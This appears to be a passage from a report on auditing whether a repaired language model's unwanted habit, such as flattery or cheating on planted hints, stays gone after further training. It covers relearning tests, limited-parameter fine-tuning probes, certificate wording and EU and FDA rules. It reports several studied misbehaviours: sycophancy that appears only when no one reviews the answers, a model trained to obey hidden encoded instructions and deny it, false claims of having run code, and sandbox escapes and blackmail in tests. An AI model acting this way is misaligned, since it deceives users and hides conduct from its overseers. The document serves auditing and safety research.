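Part of PEARL's advantage also depends on the brief preceding SFT. Without it, GRPO with eight rollouts per question started at 0.25% and reached only 3.2% after 18,000 examples. With 24 rollouts, matching PEARL's total, GRPO reached 1.5%, against PEARL's 0.1%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward and judged the results, so the researchers rescored the answers with three other judges. PEARL's rate stayed below 1.4% with all three.

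Unrelated reasoning problems didn't bring this misbehaviour back. The SFT model's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the others hardly moved.

PEARL was not always the most durable method. When He et al. repeated the cued task on Qwen3-4B, the PEARL and SFT models both cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated less. They suggest that SFT benefits when its data targets the cue directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT was less durable on GPT-OSS-20B, where the data was targeted in the same way.

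### Why further training sometimes helps

The researchers who compared five algorithms also retrained their repaired models, and concluded that harmless training does not reactivate a suppressed behaviour. Further SFT usually reduced the behaviour. On average, the smaller Qwen and Llama models that SFT had repaired followed the planted hint on 47% of new questions before this further training and 33% after it. The rate for models that DPO had failed to repair fell from 89% to 36%.

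These results seem to conflict with He and colleagues', but the two may be reconcilable, because in both experiments further training brought models with different rates to similar ones. The other three algorithms left the models at between 67% and 82%, and further SFT brought all of them to about 35%. Models that had never learned to cheat ended at 28% to 30% after similar training. In He and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-4B, GRPO had failed, leaving the cheating rate at 74.8%, while SFT and PEARL had reduced it to 3.9% and 1.6%. After further training on 6,000 unrelated problems, all three models were between 4.0% and 5.2%.

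Further SFT may therefore move the rate towards a level set mostly by the base model and the new data. A repair that left the rate above that level would then seem to improve, and one that left it below would seem to wear off. The GPT-OSS-20B results fit this only partly, because the PEARL model's rate ended well below the SFT model's. Either PEARL's effect was more lasting or 6,000 problems weren't enough to remove it.

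The data also differed. While He and colleagues used long reasoning problems, the five-algorithm team retrained on multiple-choice questions, the format in which the models had cheated, so each example gave some practice at answering honestly. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, since the untouched GPT-OSS-20B followed hints 26.1% of the time on one measure and at least 88.5% on the other.

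Removal did not last with at least one algorithm, DPO. In its one success, DPO had reduced metadata cheating in the 20-billion-parameter model to 31%. A later round of DPO, meant only to improve the model's answers, raised the rate to 90.5%.

The Qwen3-4B result shows a flaw in the test. If unrelated training removes cheating even from a model that nobody successfully repaired, a low rate afterwards is no evidence for the repair. The company should therefore also train the old, flattering release and a clean model that never flattered on the bookkeeping problems. Suppose the flattery rate goes from 60% to 55% in the old release, from 5% to 6% in the clean model, and from 2% to 35% in the repaired one. Then the repair clearly failed to last. If the old release instead drops to 5%, the company needs different training data to test the repair.

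### How fast a model relearns

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models to check whether relearning speed can distinguish suppression from removal. He taught small language models the birth cities of invented people, then prepared two kinds of reference model. One was never trained on 48 of these people. The other was taught their birth cities and then trained, with its lower layers frozen, to stop giving them, so the facts were certainly still in the model.

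Ordinary questions didn't distinguish the suppressed model from the never-taught model. Kaleem then ran a relearning test, retraining each model on facts about half of the 48 invented people and testing it on the other half. One person's birth city reveals nothing about another's, so the retraining didn't teach the models the test answers. His score was the chance that a randomly chosen fact from the suppressed model improved more than one from the never-taught model. A score of 50% would mean no difference, and the relearning test scored 65% to 80%.

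Kaleem then tested two real unlearning methods, and the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity found little or no trace of the forgotten cities, but the models still relearned them faster than a model that had never been taught them. A developer who had checked only the internal activity would have concluded that the facts were gone. The models had at most 600 million parameters, and Kaleem ran the relearning test against only one never-taught model, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere.

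Kaleem also found a sign of suppression that can be detected without retraining. A model that never learned someone's birth city should not rank the true answer far below other cities. Every model that had unlearned the facts gave the true answer a much lower probability than the model that was never taught them. The equivalent for the flattering assistant would be avoiding praise for weak plans far more strongly than a model that never had the problem.

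How much fast relearning reveals about a model's past depends on the ability. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had once had it. For subject–verb agreement in models trained on web text, the ratio was 0.8 to 2.7. When the ratio is close to one, learning speed can't show whether a model had the ability before.

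The birth-city design is also hard to apply to habits. If the company retrains the assistant to flatter restaurant owners and then asks about software start-ups, even a model that never flattered before will probably generalise from one to the other. The test still works, but only by comparison with that clean model.

### Fine-tuning as a probe

The auditor can turn this difference in learning speed into a search for hidden behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. With so little freedom, a model may struggle to build a new behaviour but can still broaden one it already has. If e(p) is the judge's score for the behaviour after training a share p of the weights, they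 compute

R = e(p) / e(1).

A value near 1 means that a small share of the weights was enough to learn the behaviour as fully as unrestricted training would.

They first tried this on five Qwen3-8B models, each with a behaviour such as sycophancy that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard methods for eliciting hidden behaviour failed to separate these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the weights on 450 examples separated all five, and the auditor didn't need to know the trigger. When too few weights were trained, the models learned nothing, and when too many were trained, the clean models learned as much as the others.

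The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly. The researchers tested seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, including one that argued against AI regulation. For that model, they used examples that dismissed internal safety checks and favoured rapid deployment. The method again separated the models from the original Qwen. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had picked these seven partly for showing their behaviours clearly before any fine-tuning.

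The method also worked on behaviours nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it didn't run, though only a large automated search had found prompts that cause this. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. That result fits the hypothesis, but safety training could also have made the other two harder to teach. A better comparison would use a model that resembles Qwen but never falsely claims to have run code.

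Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so an auditor can only test for behaviours they already suspect. With a repaired model, the auditor already knows which behaviour to test for. The company could train the old release, the repaired model and a clean model on the same examples of flattery, allowing 5% of each model's weights to change. If the repaired model learned as slowly as the clean one, that would be some evidence that the behaviour had been removed. Nobody seems to have tried the method on repaired models yet, and a model trained to resist flattery might learn slowly because of that training, even if the original behaviour had not been removed.

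### When the audit erases the behaviour

Fine-tuning can also destroy what an auditor is looking for. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in an encoded form, and to deny doing so. The model obeyed 81% of these instructions and confessed less than 1% of the time. The researchers then gave it honesty training, in which models practise admitting to wrong answers, and confessions rose to 59%.

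After this training, the model obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, and it confessed on 28% of prompts that contained none. The audit was therefore less successful than it looked, because the training had mostly taught the model to confess while removing the behaviour it was supposed to confess to.

Training on 500 ordinary instruction-following examples reduced obedience from 82% to 8%, so the honesty content of the honesty training had little to do with the erasure. In a smaller check on a model that flattered users in 22 of 25 answers, the same honesty training eliminated the flattery. Before that training, the model effusively praised a question about when the Berlin Wall fell. Afterwards it answered only with an incorrect date, 1985.

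Limited-parameter fine-tuning has the opposite risk, since its examples show the behaviour and could teach it to a clean model. In either case the auditor should work on a copy and measure the behaviour before and after. A retraining test can also mislead by changing the copy. If retraining on bookkeeping problems erases the last traces of flattery, the copy will pass, but those traces will remain in the original, which the company's customers are using.

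### Repairs that wear off

A repair is something the model learned, so later training can erode it, as it can other learned behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this on two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid committing murder and secretly copying data out in simulated scenarios. One version had learned this from example responses, while the other had first trained on documents explaining the principles behind those responses. Both then trained on harmless general questions with answers that Qwen had written.

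At its worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the second had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Scores on hard science questions recovered during the same training, so a developer who measured only ability would have seen the model improve.

The order of training seems to matter. When de la Fuente and Conmy added Qwen's own answers after the safety examples, the model's ability recovered but the improvement in its behaviour eroded. When they mixed the answers with the safety examples from the start, the model kept both its ability and the improvement.

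Developers can also build a repair into the weights without training. Activation steering finds a direction d in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a behaviour, by comparing average activity on prompts that do and don't bring it out. To embed the change permanently, the developer takes each matrix W that feeds into this activity and replaces it with

W′ = W − ddᵀW.

If d has length 1, then dᵀW′z = dᵀWz − dᵀWz = 0 for every input z, so the output of the edited matrix has no component along d.

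Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made edits of this kind to five models, using refusal of harmful requests as the behaviour to remove. In two of the models, they weakened the direction without deleting it. The edits reduced the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Training the models on a general instruction dataset, in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal, then raised the rate to 61%. On average, the edits lost 69% of their effect. After reinforcement learning on different data, the loss was only 2%, but the setups differed too much to show which algorithm is safer.

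Results varied widely between models. One Llama model's refusal rate returned to 45%, while SOLAR-10.7B's returned fully to its original level. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average after the same supervised training. The dataset contained few examples that directly opposed this edit, which may explain why it lasted better.

The behaviour returned even though fine-tuning restored, on average, only 0.4% of the strength that the edits had removed along the steered directions. The models apparently refused through another mechanism, although Glass and colleagues didn't trace it. An auditor who inspected the weights and relied on finding the edit intact would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was still gone.

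### What a passed test leaves open

The result can depend on the amount of training and the learning rate. With 500 cheating examples, SFT and PEARL looked almost equally durable on GPT-OSS-20B, at 7.5% and 5.8%, but with 2,000 they were nearly 14 points apart. At five times the usual learning rate, PEARL's advantage in the cued task no longer held after 2,000 examples. A company that stops its test after 6,000 bookkeeping problems therefore doesn't know whether the removal would last for a customer who trains on 60,000 or at a higher learning rate.

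The company also has no result for other data. Refusals were so rare in Glass and colleagues' dataset that a developer could easily have described the dataset as unrelated to refusal. A customer's archive of sales emails might likewise contain occasional praise for bad ideas. The company can choose test data that resembles what customers are likely to use, including some with a little flattery, but it can't test every dataset in advance.

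Glass and colleagues point to evidence that storing a model's weights at lower precision, which involves no training, can restore knowledge the model had supposedly unlearned. A retraining test at full precision wouldn't cover cases where a hosting company lowers the precision.

Even a good baseline can't rule out the return of a habit that any model could pick up. If the repaired assistant and a clean one both start flattering after 2,000 flattering examples, the repair has left no detectable head start. But the repaired assistant will still flatter after that training, and a customer who collects thumbs-up clicks from founders may provide it unintentionally.

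## What a certificate of removal could say

No auditor should sign a statement that the company "has removed the flattery", because that would cover every possible input and every later round of training. An auditor could sign a narrower statement, such as the following example for the flattering assistant, in which all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The reply praises a business plan that loses money on every sale, or fails to mention the loss. The judge model, using the attached instructions, caught 285 of 300 such replies that people had labelled. |
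| Model | Release 4.2, identified by the hash of its weights, with the attached system prompt, at temperature 0.7, without tools. |
| Inputs | 3,000 new weak plans in English, each in a single message from a user who calls the plan their own. One reply to each. |
| Result | The judge flagged none of the replies. At 95% confidence, the rate on inputs of this kind is below 0.11%. On the same plans, release 4.1 had a rate of 58%. Release 4.2 still praised 455 of 500 sound plans. |
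| Test awareness | The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 60 of the 3,000 runs. The auditor could not measure suspicion that the model did not write down. |
| Retraining | The auditor trained a copy on 6,000 bookkeeping problems, at the learning rate in the annex, and tested it on 1,000 new plans after every 1,000 problems. Its highest rate was 0.4%. After the same training, release 4.1 was at 55%, and release 3.0, from before the habit began, was at 0.3%. |
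| Access | The auditor ran the weights of all three releases and searched the post-training data, but did not see the pretraining data. |
| End of validity | The certificate lapses if the developer changes the weights, system prompt, filters or numerical precision, if anyone shows a higher rate on inputs of this kind, or on 1 June 2027. |

The limit of 0.11% is the usual 0.10% for 3,000 clean replies, raised slightly because the judge misses one flattering reply in 20.

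The result for release 4.1 matters as much as the limit. If the old release had also scored zero on these plans, the test probably couldn't have detected the habit, and a score of zero for the new release would be little evidence that the habit was gone. The auditor should also define what counts as praise before seeing any replies. Otherwise, they may be tempted to decide afterwards that "an ambitious idea" doesn't count.

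### Words that would overclaim

Small changes in wording would make the certificate claim more than the tests support. "The assistant no longer flatters users" omits the limit on the rate and extends the result to poems, CVs and plans in other languages. "Fewer than one user in 900 will see flattery" turns the 0.11% figure into a prediction about real users, who may mention things that none of the auditor's 3,000 plans contain. "Resistant to fine-tuning" is wrong unless the auditor adds "on 6,000 bookkeeping problems at this learning rate". "The developer has fixed the cause" needs different evidence, such as results from a model retrained without the suspected data or reward.

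The auditor can still use the word "removed" if the certificate states its scope, as in "removed on inputs of this kind, and still below 1% after the further training listed here". If nobody ran the retraining test, the accurate word is "reduced", and if nobody tested the old release either, it is "not detected".

### Who could sign it today

A developer could fill in every row, since it has the weights, the data and usually the old releases, but it would be certifying its own product. An outsider with only API access can define the behaviour, write the inputs and report the result, but can't prove which model answered or retrain and inspect a copy of the weights.

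Open-weight models are the easiest case because anyone can download the file, compute its hash and train a copy. Facchini points out that an organisation running such a model on its own machines controls when it changes, so an ordinary audit stays valid. The access row would still have little in it for most of these models, because few developers publish their training data as the makers of Olmo do.

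Government testers are somewhere in between. AISI has tested Anthropic's models before release, but users have to trust that the configuration they get is the one AISI tested.

Developers already publish some of what the specimen certificate contains. Anthropic has reported that the rate at which its models used credentials or files from outside a test sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. It has also reported faults that got worse, such as Mythos 5.1's weaker honesty under pressure. OpenAI named the goblin habit, traced its probable cause and listed its fixes. These reports track a particular behaviour from one model to the next, which makes them more useful than a general assurance of safety. But a lower rate in a new release does not show whether more training would bring the behaviour back.

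### What the EU Code asks of developers

The EU comes closest to requiring a document like the specimen. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and those companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that this part would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

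A company that signs the Code has to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. Parts of this report closely match the specimen. The company has to supply the system prompt, describe the versions on offer, and give the results of its evaluations with at least five random samples from each. It has to list foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold, much like the specimen's last row. It also has to describe the limits of its safety measures, and the Code's example is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify.

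The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think its case has been materially undermined. One example in the Code is further post-training that materially changes the model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes.

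### Relying on an earlier model

The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a developer reuse evidence from an older model. The older one must normally have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, although models already on the market before the Code appeared can also qualify. The developer then has to meet three conditions for the new model:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
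2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no difference between the models, including in their propensities, that would foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

This rule makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a model that does worse than its predecessor on a test of hacking skill is unlikely to be a much better hacker. It works less well for habits. The flattering assistant could score the same on every benchmark while praising twice as many weak plans, and the third condition would reveal this only if someone had measured the praise. The rule also doesn't help with a fault that both models share, which the developer would have to find when assessing the older model.

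### Risks, not named behaviours

Signatories must assess four risks for every model the Code covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks of comparable scale. The Code lists propensities such as discriminatory bias, making things up and resisting changes to the model's goals, but as possible sources of these risks.

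A developer therefore has no general duty to track a named habit from release to release. Gemini's blackmail in contrived scenarios would plausibly matter to an assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's goblins would not matter to any of the four risks, nor would flattery about business plans unless it were part of something much larger. The Code's closest requirement is that the Model Report describe how the model's propensities and training differ from those of the developer's other models on the market, which a developer could do in a few general sentences.

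That limit is defensible, because requiring a certificate for every verbal tic would make the important reports harder to find. But some dangerous behaviours will first look like harmless quirks, and a company that records only large risks may have no baseline when a quirk becomes dangerous. Signatories do have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and keeping the results could give them a baseline.

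### What outside evaluators get

Under the Code, a company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to that version's written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Access to the version with the fewest safety measures helps in an audit of persistence because a filter or an extra round of training may mask a behaviour that is visible in an earlier version.

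The company also promises not to train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep a test set private. It can't punish evaluators for publishing if they follow the Code's conditions, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

However, the company may provide all of this through an API. The access measure doesn't oblige it to hand over weights, training data or retired releases, and the duty disappears if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. An evaluator with the minimum access could complete the result row of the specimen but not the retraining row, and couldn't check the training data. Access to that data made a big difference in Anthropic's auditing game.

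### Rules in the United States

Ristea and Mavroudis summarise California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as requiring developers to assess systemic risks and to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system. Like the EU Code, it starts from risk rather than a named behaviour.

A narrower rule in New York City does set a time limit. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit of any AI tool they use in hiring, and they can rely on each audit for up to a year. The fixed period is a weakness because the model inside the tool may change the week after the audit.

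On Facchini's reading, the EU AI Act has a related gap. A company that sells a high-risk system has to monitor it throughout its life, but if the system runs on another company's model, that other company decides when the model changes. The Act sets no notice period for such changes.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with retrained models for longer than most regulators. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect safety. A law from December 2022 allows an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its intended changes, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again.

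The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker plans. The second sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results a new version must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks of those changes. Test data should be independent of the training data and usually come from different sites.

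For the flattering assistant, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new candid reviews. Each new version would have to flatter fewer than 10 of 2,000 new weak plans and still praise at least 85% of sound ones. The company would set those numbers before any training, so it couldn't relax them after a disappointing result.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize it. The FDA also recommends that labels tell users about the plan and describe the changes made under it. If a maker seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older one with a plan, it has to compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small changes from gradually moving the baseline.

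Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers found that makers with differing levels of experience could get a plan approved, but they could not identify what kept other makers from using one.

### Where the comparison fails

A device that checks for skin cancer does a single task, so its maker can list the ways it might get worse, but there is no such list for a general assistant. The plan above would catch a return of the flattery but not a new habit of inventing market statistics, because it sets no limit on invented statistics. A change plan also works best for modifications whose effects the maker can predict, whereas retraining a general model changes many behaviours at once.

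The maker of a medical device may not control changes to the AI model inside it. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes that these devices accept open-ended inputs and can change when another company updates the model, and it asks how device makers should detect such updates.

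The paper suggests that a model developer could file confidential information about its model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications without seeing it. The same idea would help auditors of other products, whose certificates could cite a hash and a training record that only a regulator can open. The paper is not binding, and the FDA has not settled whether it already has the legal powers to do all this.

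Change plans also haven't been tested on a language model in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. The largest difference, though, is that the FDA can refuse permission to sell a device. Device makers want a change plan because it spares them a new application, and a chatbot developer that needs no permission to release a model doesn't have that incentive.

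### Auditing a whole class of models

Facchini suggests testing a behaviour across a provider's successive models instead of certifying one model at a time. The result would still apply after any single model was retired. The main drawback is the extra testing, since the last round of the fairness study alone took 194,400 API calls.

Predicting the next release from past ones suits a bias that many models share, but it can't support a certificate of removal. An auditor who finds a habit in ten releases out of ten can reasonably expect it in the eleventh, but ten clean releases are much weaker evidence that the eleventh will be clean. Even if releases were independent of one another, ten clean ones would show, at 95% confidence, only that no more than 26% of releases have the habit. The next release could also be trained with a new reward signal, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was.

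### A version record with each response

Facchini also wants every response labelled with the model that produced it. A plain label would be easy to add, but it might leave out changes that matter. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. A useful record would list the weights, the system prompt and the filters separately.

A certificate can also be too detailed to be useful. OpenAI's fingerprint codes changed so often that auditors couldn't use them, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the company now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API. Providers may also object that a detailed record would reveal how they run their service.

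A label is only as trustworthy as the provider that writes it. Signatures from protected hardware would be stronger evidence, and some cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. Both would require expensive engineering, and hardware signatures would not stop a provider that controlled the entire signing system from cheating.

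### Repeat audits after a change

A third proposal would require a new audit whenever the model changes. This fits the specimen's last row better than New York's yearly cycle does. But it depends on someone announcing the change, and none of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed that.

Frequent audits could also become a formality, or discourage developers from fixing faults quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, and a rule requiring a full audit before any change would have kept that update in use longer. Tying each certificate to an exact configuration avoids part of this problem, because a developer that restores a certified version can rely on that version's existing certificate. For other changes, the size of the audit could depend on what changed. A new system prompt might need only the 3,000 plans again, while new weights would also need the retraining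 test.

### Keeping old versions

The comparisons in the specimen require releases 4.1 and 3.0, so someone must have kept them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. The EU Code requires signatories to keep certain documents, including descriptions of a model's evaluations, for at least ten years after the model's release, but the weights are not among them.

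Storing a model is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model years later costs more because the auditor needs suitable hardware and working copies of the old software. To reproduce what users saw, the developer also has to keep the system prompt and filters.

Security is a more serious objection, because every preserved model is another one that someone could steal. A developer may also have a legal reason to delete a model trained on data it had no right to use. Holding the old releases in one secure place, where approved auditors can run tests but can't copy the weights, would reduce the risk of theft. It would also give outside auditors the access they need to test these models, which they rarely have now.
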